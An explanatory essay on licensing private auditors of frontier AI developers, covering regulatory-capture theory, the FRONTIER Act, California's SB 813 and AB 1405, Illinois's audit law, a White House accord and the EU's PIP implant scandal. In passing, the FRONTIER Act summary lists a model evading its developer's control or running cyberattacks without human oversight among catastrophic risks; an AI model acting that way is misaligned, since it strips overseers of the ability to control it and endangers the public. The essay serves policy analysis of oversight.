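# Government licensing of private safety auditors: regulatory capture, political misuse and lessons from other industries

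## What it means for a government to license private safety auditors

When a government licenses private safety auditors, it decides which private organisations may check companies for safety and delegates part of its own checking work to them. Governments have used such arrangements in finance, medicine and aviation for decades. American laws and bills now extend the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The term for a private auditor in these laws and bills is independent verification organization (IVO).

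### The chain from legislature to public

A licensing scheme involves five parties. A legislature passes the statute that creates the scheme. A licensing agency, which may be an existing department or a new commission, decides which organisations may act as auditors and can withdraw that permission. A licensed auditor, which may be a business or a non-profit, examines an audited company. The fifth party is the public, who use the company's product or live with its side effects and mostly cannot check its safety themselves.

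The statute authorises the agency to license auditors, and the licence authorises an auditor to assess companies. The auditor's verdict then has some legal effect on the company, such as permission to sell or protection from certain lawsuits. The company opens its records and systems to the auditor, and the auditor shows its methods and results to the agency. The company usually pays the fee, so the auditor depends for income on the firm it is judging.

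*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which frontier developers must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. An expert group acts as the licensing agency and judges applicants against a broad principle: their work should warrant high confidence that a model does not help non-state groups produce any toxin on a federal list. The group decides what "high confidence" means in practice and may later add measurable targets. It re-examines licensees as methods improve, and those that fail can lose their licences.

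Participation can be voluntary, as in the scheme Dean Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A commission licenses private bodies, and each body publishes safety and security standards and audits its client companies once a year. A certified company gains a safe harbour, which protects it from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The company loses this protection if it acts recklessly or deceitfully, or if it loses its certificate. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, all of that body's clients lose their protection at once. Ball intends this harsh result, which gives companies a reason to avoid auditors known for leniency, since one careless client could cause the others to lose their protection.

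### Product licences, accreditation and state inspectors

Licensing more often applies to products and professions than to auditors. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, the 2019 version of Clark and Hadfield's proposal, defines it as a duty to obtain authorisation before offering goods or services, and to keep it afterwards. An agency that licenses an auditor decides whose judgement the law will accept, and may never examine the audited product itself, as it would when licensing a medicine.

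In *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, Ball describes the Trump administration's restrictions on new models as a licensing regime in all but name. He thinks that licensing products suits AI badly because developers produce many models, may soon alter them daily or hourly, and use some internally. His auditors would therefore examine the conduct of the whole company. Licensing auditors and licensing products can overlap, though. In the European Union, member states designate private certifiers, which approve medical devices one product at a time.

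Private safety checks often take place without a licence. Frontier developers already hire outside research groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. Nike, Apple and Walmart write safety and labour standards into their supply contracts, and a purchasing company may pay an outside monitor to enforce them. A trade body can accredit such monitors, which gives buyers some evidence of their competence, but unaccredited monitors can still sell their services, and clients can usually ignore a bad report without legal consequences. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that the difference is the power to grant and withdraw permission, which only a government has. By that test, Ball's scheme counts as licensing even though companies join it voluntarily, because only a licensed body's certificate gives them the safe harbour.

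Under state inspection, the agency employs the inspectors directly, public money pays them, and the company has no say in who inspects it. A government that uses private auditors gives up some or all of this, so it needs a good reason.

### The case for private auditors

Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the developers that a scheme like theirs would cover. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn demands such as "safe" or "unbiased" into tests nearly as fast as AI develops, and that if industry does this instead, private people will decide questions of value for everyone else. Their example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which obliges a business to set itself objectives such as fairness but leaves it to work out what fairness requires.

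The proposal divides the work between government and licensed private regulators. Government sets the required outcome, either as a number (such as an accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle (such as public confidence in road safety). The private regulators devise the methods for achieving it. Besides auditing, they may write rules, monitor companies continuously and impose fines. Companies must buy these services from one of the regulators but may switch to another. The prospect of revenue is supposed to draw investors and engineers into building oversight tools, as it has drawn them into building AI. A government agency would also have fewer organizations to oversee, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

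The private regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency and never on strictness, because each must show that it achieves the government's outcome in order to keep its licence. This is plausible where the agency can measure the outcome, as with car accidents, which happen often enough to count. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a red-teaming company prevented, so in the case closest to frontier AI the agency relies on expert opinion about the quality of the testing. That makes it much harder to catch a regulator that quietly eases its tests to please clients. Licensing regulators also does less to reduce the number of organisations the agency must oversee at the frontier, where there are few developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators.

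Ball's case is more practical. People able to audit a frontier developer earn far more than government pay scales allow, and they expect large amounts of computing power without a long procurement process. The audits still have to be invented, perhaps as continuous checks that AI systems help run, and government agencies seldom lead in that kind of work. Foreign governments may also accept a private body's findings more readily than those of an American agency whose politics change with each administration, which would spare developers some duplicate regulation abroad.

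Ball discloses in Hyperdimensional that he is affiliated with Fathom, the organisation behind the term IVO, and that he was about to join OpenAI at the time of writing, but he presents the proposal as his own. Andrew Freedman, Hadfield's co-author on the limits of markets, is Fathom's chief executive. Several of the main arguments for licensed private auditors therefore come from people with a stake in either the auditing side or the audited side, though the arguments may still be right.

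The argument about pay seems weaker than the one about speed and invention. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Ball grants that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff, so he does not list recruitment among the problems peculiar to government. The 2026 essay mentions an expert who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and whom the administration hired to run its AI testing centre. Senior officials dismissed him within days, which a higher salary would not have prevented.

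Whether other countries accept an auditor depends on how the licensing is designed. An auditor that holds only an American licence, which an American agency can revoke, is not very independent of American politics. Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by having each country issue its own licences. In their example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems by three different methods. One country licenses all seven, and two others each refuse to license the regulators whose method they distrust. A company then picks a regulator licensed in the markets it wants to enter.

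### What counts as regulatory capture

The standard worry about any such scheme is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The modern theory goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, although the article never uses the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). The article argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly to their benefit. The state can compel people, which no private firm can lawfully do, and an industry with enough political strength will try to use that power to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitutes or fix prices.

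One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so if railway interests helped to shape the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones. Stigler found that pattern across 48 states. He also found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more openly. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the line.

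The Texas rule is hard to explain innocently. The correlations are another matter, since they show who gained and leave open who acted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to exactly this step from effects to motives. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. On their definition capture requires that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

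- state what the public interest was, in terms specific enough that someone could prove the statement wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Few accusations of regulatory capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of evidence. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would eventually come round to the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome and is not evidence of what the commission later did. They accept that their high standard will miss some real cases, but they judge false alarms to be more common.

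Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. Stigler had mostly worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. They also include cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's way of thinking, but only if the industry set out to bring this about.

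Their first requirement is easier to meet under one of the two AI proposals than under the other. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose of the statute can stand in for the public interest. Hadfield and Clark's design supplies such a measure, because the government states the outcomes. Ball's would not at first, because his auditors would begin by checking developers against safety plans that the developers had written themselves. Ball calls this a legitimate criticism and replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that time is short. Even if all of that is true, an auditor could do honest work while the standard itself favoured the industry, and an observer would have little to measure the bias against.

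### Two targets for capture, and a different failure

An industry can influence a licensing scheme through the licensing agency or through the auditors. It can obtain lenient conditions for auditors by lobbying the agency or by exploiting the agency's need for information that only companies hold. It can also press the auditors directly. Hadfield and Clark say that adding a layer of private regulators creates a risk that they and their clients will collude to cheat on the government's goals. Pressing an auditor is easy because a company can take its business elsewhere, and it may not even need to threaten to do so. An auditor that softens a report for fear of losing a client who never asked for anything has a conflict of interest. That conflict falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but the public is no safer than if the client had asked.

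Staffing can also lead to capture. Ball expects some of the auditors' experts to come from frontier developers, and they may still have money invested there. He suggests making them sell such holdings, barring recent industry employees from auditors' boards, or capping those employees' share of the staff. Stigler predicted that every trade with enough political power will try to control entry. This applies to auditors too, because established auditors have reason to ask the agency for licence conditions that newcomers cannot meet.

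Political misuse is a separate failure from capture, in which officials use a safety power to reward or punish particular firms for reasons other than safety. Stigler opened his article by calling the state a potential "resource or threat" to every industry, and political misuse concerns the threat, while capture concerns the resource. Because the pressure comes from the state, looking for the industry's intent would not reveal this kind of misuse. The two failures can overlap, as when a company persuades officials to act against its rival.

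Closer control by elected politicians may weaken an industry's hold on an agency, but it also makes the agency easier for those politicians to misuse. Ball tries to limit this danger by giving the commission a narrow job. It would judge whether applicants are technically able to do the audits, and it would have no general power to write rules. But it would keep an absolute right to withdraw licences, and under his scheme all of an auditor's clients lose their protection when its licence is withdrawn. An official who wanted to hurt one developer could therefore target its auditor.

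Any scheme of this kind has to answer five questions, and the two proposals already differ on some of them.

- Who gets a licence? In Hadfield and Clark's example a group of technical experts decides. Ball prefers a commission of officials and outside appointees.
- Who chooses and pays the auditor? The audited company chooses in both designs, and in Hadfield and Clark's it also pays.
- Who can judge the work? Hadfield and Clark concede that the agency will still need technical experts of its own, the very people whom governments struggle to hire.
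- Who checks the auditor? Both designs rely on regular reviews by the agency, and Hadfield and Clark hope that rival auditors will report one another.
- Who can shut a firm out? An agency can end an auditor's business by revoking its licence. Where certification is compulsory, an auditor's refusal can keep a developer off the market.

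## The AI auditor schemes enacted and proposed by the end of 2026

Approving AI auditors and requiring companies to hire them are separate policies, and different American states adopted each in 2026. California passed two laws under which the state will register or approve auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but apparently doesn't license auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine the two policies for the biggest companies. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but no law backs the promise.

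### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Department of Commerce would be the licensing agency, and an Under Secretary for AI Security appointed by the Secretary would decide who may act as an IVO. A June discussion draft had given that job to a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

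The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and a company must pass both thresholds to enter a tier.

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
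| Frontier developer | any | any | none required |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | yearly audit by a third party, who needs no licence |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | the same yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The revenue threshold may leave out some of those companies. A laboratory that raises and spends $10 billion before it has many paying customers would stay in the middle tier, however capable its models were. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years but may only raise them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the rules to it.

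### How an auditor would get and lose a licence

An applicant submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes the benchmarks and methods the applicant will use to judge a developer, how it will prescribe corrective action and check the results, and how it will keep its methods up to date as models change. It also lists any subcontractors and the staff's technical qualifications. The department must set up a procedure for forming panels of experts on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licences.

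To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving biological-weapons help that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

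This definition makes the safety test a comparison of risks and benefits, so a very useful model could pass at a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail. The auditor would have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, and skill at red-teaming is little help in estimating benefits. The developer is the obvious source of figures on them. In Hadfield and Clark's terms, the government has stated an outcome, but it is a broad principle, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

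The bill leaves the details of independence to regulations, which the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days of enactment. These regulations must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. For the yearly audit in the middle tier, the bill forbids any payment that depends on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs contains no such rules, though the regulations could add them. It requires only that the developer "retain" an IVO, which suggests that the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

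The regulations must also list findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. At a minimum these are:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
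- the IVO has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model falls short if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model fell short because the developer did not apply that remedy. This exception discourages leniency, because an auditor that leaves a weakness out of its report to please a client could later lose its licence over it. The incentive depends, however, on somebody discovering that the model fell short. Catastrophes are rare, so the discovery would usually have to come from government experts who disagree with the IVO, and the department would need to have such experts.

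The rule on obsolete methods is tougher on the auditor, since an honest IVO could lose its business because the technology had changed. It may still be the right rule, because tests that are only a year old can miss new AI abilities. It also leaves much to the judgement of the official who applies it.

### From the auditor's report to corrective action

A very large developer would have to retain an IVO within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. If no applicant qualifies, that year would never start. A company that becomes a very large developer later would have 90 days. If the department uses its full 180 days to write the regulations, the first deadline would fall about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest.

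The IVO assesses whether the developer's governance, monitoring, response to detected risks and published safety plan are adequate, including for models that the developer uses only internally. On request, the developer must promptly provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

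How often to report is for the IVO to decide, but the gap may not exceed six months. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal opportunity to negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The lead partner signs a certificate that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflict of interest. The following steps then run from the day the developer receives the report:

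- Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended correction.
- Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it publishes a redacted copy of the report.

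If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order suspending the model. The Under Secretary may also demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This would allow a check on the first IVO's work, although the bill does not require a different IVO to do it.

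A developer that breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill requires the developer to answer the recommendations but does not itself require it to carry them out. The regulations may specify circumstances that make corrective action mandatory. Until they do, a developer could receive an opinion that its response is inadequate and forward it to the Under Secretary on time without changing anything. The emergency order is available only for imminent danger, so a serious weakness short of that could remain for several reporting cycles.

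### The auditor's immunity and the yearly report on the market

The FRONTIER Act shields the licensed auditor from lawsuits and gives developers no comparable protection. If a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that an IVO assessed while licensed, nobody can sue the IVO for the resulting loss under federal or state law, except through a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The claimant must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases, and cannot demand documents from the IVO until the court has dealt with any motion to dismiss. By law, an IVO that met its obligations and followed the department's guidance has not committed wilful misconduct.

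The likely argument for this immunity is that few organisations would audit a frontier developer if one missed flaw could expose them to claims for a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity extends well beyond honest mistakes. A careless auditor would owe nothing to the people hurt. Because the exception covers only death and physical injury, the owners of property destroyed in a cyberattack could not sue even an IVO that had deliberately falsified its report. The bill forbids knowing misrepresentation by IVOs, but the fines in that section apply to developers. The main sanction for an auditor is losing its licence, so the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences is very important.

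The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report to it every year on how many IVOs are licensed, their capacity to meet demand and any barriers to new entrants. It would also evaluate how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry and recommend changes. The office would have no duty to re-examine individual audits.

### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

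As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 was close to the safe harbour that Ball proposes. The state Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, which the bill then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If an AI model or application was certified when it caused harm, the certificate would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

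The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, called the bill's protection from lawsuits "near total immunity". The analysts imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The analysts also expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for clients, and doubted that the Attorney General had the capacity to oversee them.

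The same document recorded that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify as certifiers and counted itself among them. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill wrote that it was unclear whether any American organisation, except perhaps Fathom, could meet the requirements. Fathom would have helped to write the entry conditions for a market it hoped to join, though its interest does not make the design wrong.

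Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed at that stage to weaken the shield. Certification would create a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence to the contrary. The committee then passed the bill by ten votes to none, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In the January 2026 version, McNerney removed the presumption as well and replaced the Attorney General's certifiers with IVOs and a new state commission, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

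All that survives is one sentence about evidence. Under it, the fact that someone audited an AI system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from that system. A court can consider the audit, but the audit alone doesn't decide the case. The scheme has therefore lost the main legal reward meant to attract companies.

### What California enacted

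Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), authorizes the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish what applicants have to submit and the criteria for judging them, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation.

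An applicant must describe its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. These companies may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Reasons for suspension include misstatements in the application or in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

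The agency must take advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems best, but they would also help set the terms for the people who may audit their employers. Including competitors may limit the influence of any one company, but it does little to counter interests they all share.

No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. SB 813 also does not stop undesignated auditors from working. Its designation is closer to an official mark of quality than to a licence under the test in Hadfield and Freedman's work, which is the power to grant and withdraw permission.

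AB 1405 is closer to a licence, although it uses the word "registration". From 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This would seem to include checking whether a developer follows the safety plan that Californian law requires it to publish, but probably not testing a model's capabilities for reasons unrelated to legal compliance.

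Registering takes little more than paperwork. The auditor supplies its business details, any accreditations, a description of itself in no more than 500 words and a standard operating procedure that explains which standards it applies. The law does not tell the agency to test an auditor's competence before adding it to the register. Quality control comes afterwards, through duties such as these:

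- An auditor may not examine its own work or a company in which it has a compromising interest.
- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- It must report any material gaps in the evidence or access that it received.
- It must keep its records for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct.

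Members of the public can report a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law treats accountants who comply with their own profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

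The legislature relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids individuals from seeking or accepting one only "while participating in the audit". An auditor may therefore apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, and may have that in mind while doing it.

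The state may charge auditors fees to recover the cost of running the register. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Only a few auditors may work in this field at first. If the final version costs about the same and ten auditors register, each would have to pay $500,000 to $1 million a year to cover the full cost, which small non-profit groups could hardly afford. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of administration but does not require the agency to recover all of it, so the legislature could subsidise the register.

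### The objection that the structure came before the standards

Two weeks before the signing, the Business Software Alliance wrote to McNerney to oppose SB 813 (BSA, 2026). The trade association had also opposed AB 1405 the year before, in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee (BSA, 2025). Its first objection to SB 813 was that the state would create an official class of auditors before the legislature had decided which uses of AI needed outside verification or what an audit should evaluate. California also had no general requirement for private companies to undergo AI audits. BSA argued that because audit methods vary with the system and the risk, early designation could favour particular approaches before anyone knew which worked.

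BSA also thought the entry requirements were weak. Applicants do not have to show a minimum level of experience, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independent validation of their methods. BSA wanted California to rely on international standards, and wanted companies that build or use high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's side did not reply directly to the point about timing. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, his office defended the law as a voluntary and flexible framework that carries out a recommendation from the governor's expert panel on AI. It listed the search for safety standards among the tasks the law begins. Supporters had made a fuller case in July. The Alliance for Secure AI, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection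 quotes, wrote that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that the two bills would build what was missing.

The committee's staff gave a practical reason for beginning with the auditors. Several California bills since 2025 had included compulsory AI audits, but by July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Lawmakers can never start if approving auditors and making audits compulsory must each wait for the other.

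The industry's role in removing the standards also weakens BSA's complaint that they are missing. The June 2026 version required a seven-member commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every field in which companies use AI. Amendments on 24 August deleted the commission and the standards, and BSA welcomed both deletions. BSA's position is consistent, because it wants international bodies to write the standards and notes that one of their committees has already published more than 20 on AI. But an international standard can leave the hard questions to each company, as ISO/IEC 42001 does with fairness.

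The warning about lawsuits seems better founded. BSA feared that if courts treat an audit as relevant evidence, companies will buy audits to protect themselves, and in practice the scheme will not be voluntary. It asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence or fault. Under the enacted law, failure to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, but the law has no similar provision for the lack of an audit.

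Part of the objection about timing soon weakened. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that on 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. California now requires some AI audits, though they concern children's use of chatbots and not catastrophic risk.

### Connecticut and Illinois

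The law firm WilmerHale counts California as the third state to enact a framework for state-recognised AI auditing, after Connecticut and Virginia, although McNerney's office called California's law, SB 813, the first in the nation. Connecticut's version is a pilot programme under SB 5. TechNet cited it, along with an IVO proposal in Ohio, when it argued that developers would face several state schemes with conflicting ideas of best practice. One advantage of a pilot over California's approach is that a state can try out a few auditors before it commits to a permanent system.

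In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Californian committee's analysis describes the bill as the Illinois legislature passed it, SB 315, which covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, has access to all materials it reasonably needs, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer publishes a summary, and the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the report.

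That account mentions no licence, register or state approval for the auditor. Illinois law seems to rely on the auditor's professional standards and on a signed report that discloses conflicts of interest. Generally accepted standards for auditing a frontier developer hardly exist yet, so a developer has a lot of freedom to decide who counts as competent. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the measure. OpenAI is also a member of BSA, which told California that third-party audits raise concerns that companies' own assessments do not.

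The FRONTIER Act's middle tier closely resembles the Illinois law and requires almost the same items in the auditor's report, including the list of personnel and the lead auditor's signature. If Congress passed the bill, it would also override much of what the states have done, because no state could adopt or enforce a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. The Illinois mandate appears to be such a rule. The Californian laws are more likely to survive, because SB 813 imposes no duty on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. Audits that protect children from chatbots may survive too, since the bill exempts laws on the protection of minors.

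### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has taken a lighter approach. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

The accord set no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed on them with a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls,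 and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Under these commitments, each company picks its own auditor, and no one, including the government, is responsible for approving the choice. As Stan points out, the commitments also set no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day of the year and then wait indefinitely for a result. Awkwardly, the deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the company's minimum standards are due. The company sets those standards itself, so it decides much of what the auditor checks.

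In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article published a month before the companies agreed on dates, Avani Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. The headline referred to a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation. Still, under the published commitments, nobody audits the auditors. That could change if the accord gains legal force, which the White House was considering when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

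## Granting the licences: medical device certifiers and hospital accreditors

The European Union has licensed private certifiers of medical devices since the 1990s, and American law has let private accreditors stand in for government hospital inspectors since Medicare began in the 1960s. Europe and the United States both had to decide how good a private auditor must be before the law relies on its findings, a question that California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have left mostly to future rules. Both set low standards, and Europe later raised its standards sharply and ran short of certifiers.

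### How a device gets onto the European market

The Medical Devices Directive of 1993, which governed the cases below, set broad safety requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that a product built to the relevant standard was presumed to meet the law. The manufacturer put a CE mark on it and could then sell it anywhere in the EU. Makers of low-risk devices could apply the mark without outside certification. Makers of riskier ones first needed a certificate from a notified body, a certifier (usually private) that a member state had judged competent and "notified" to the European Commission.

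The directive gave national authorities minimum criteria for choosing notified bodies. A certifier had to be independent, employ enough scientific staff to assess the devices in its field, and carry liability insurance unless the state bore that risk. For the riskiest devices, it audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning the written procedures for design, production and final inspection. It also examined the design dossier and returned periodically to check whether the company was following its procedures. It could make surprise visits and order product tests, but the directive had no rules on when to do so.

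A manufacturer could hire any notified body designated for its type of device, in any member state. A French company could use a German certifier and sell to a clinic in Spain, so each national authority was in effect licensing certifiers for the whole continent. A strict authority risked driving business away from its own country's certifiers, while most of the patients harmed by a lax one would live in other countries. In 2012 there were 78 notified bodies for medical devices. A manufacturer that expected trouble from one could try another, and it needed only one to agree, so patients' safety depended on the most lenient certifier.

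### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in the south of France in 1991, and the company became a major supplier of silicone breast implants. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German group, as its certifier. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the implant design, based on a dossier that specified a medical-grade gel made by NuSil.

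The criminal investigation established that PIP had already been filling implants since October 2002 with a gel that it made itself from industrial silicone and that did not match the dossier. A former executive said that 75 percent of implants contained this gel and that it saved the company about one million euros a year (Medical Xpress, 2012).

TÜV audited PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The German courts counted eight visits in the shorter period from 1998 to 2008, all of which PIP knew about in advance. In that period TÜV never ordered a test of an implant, and the German courts also found that it never looked at PIP's business records, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2017) recounts.

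PIP hid the home-made gel before each audit and gave the auditors thorough documents about the approved gel, describing a sound production process that PIP was not using. Even a highly competent auditor will have trouble catching this if it checks procedures on an agreed date.

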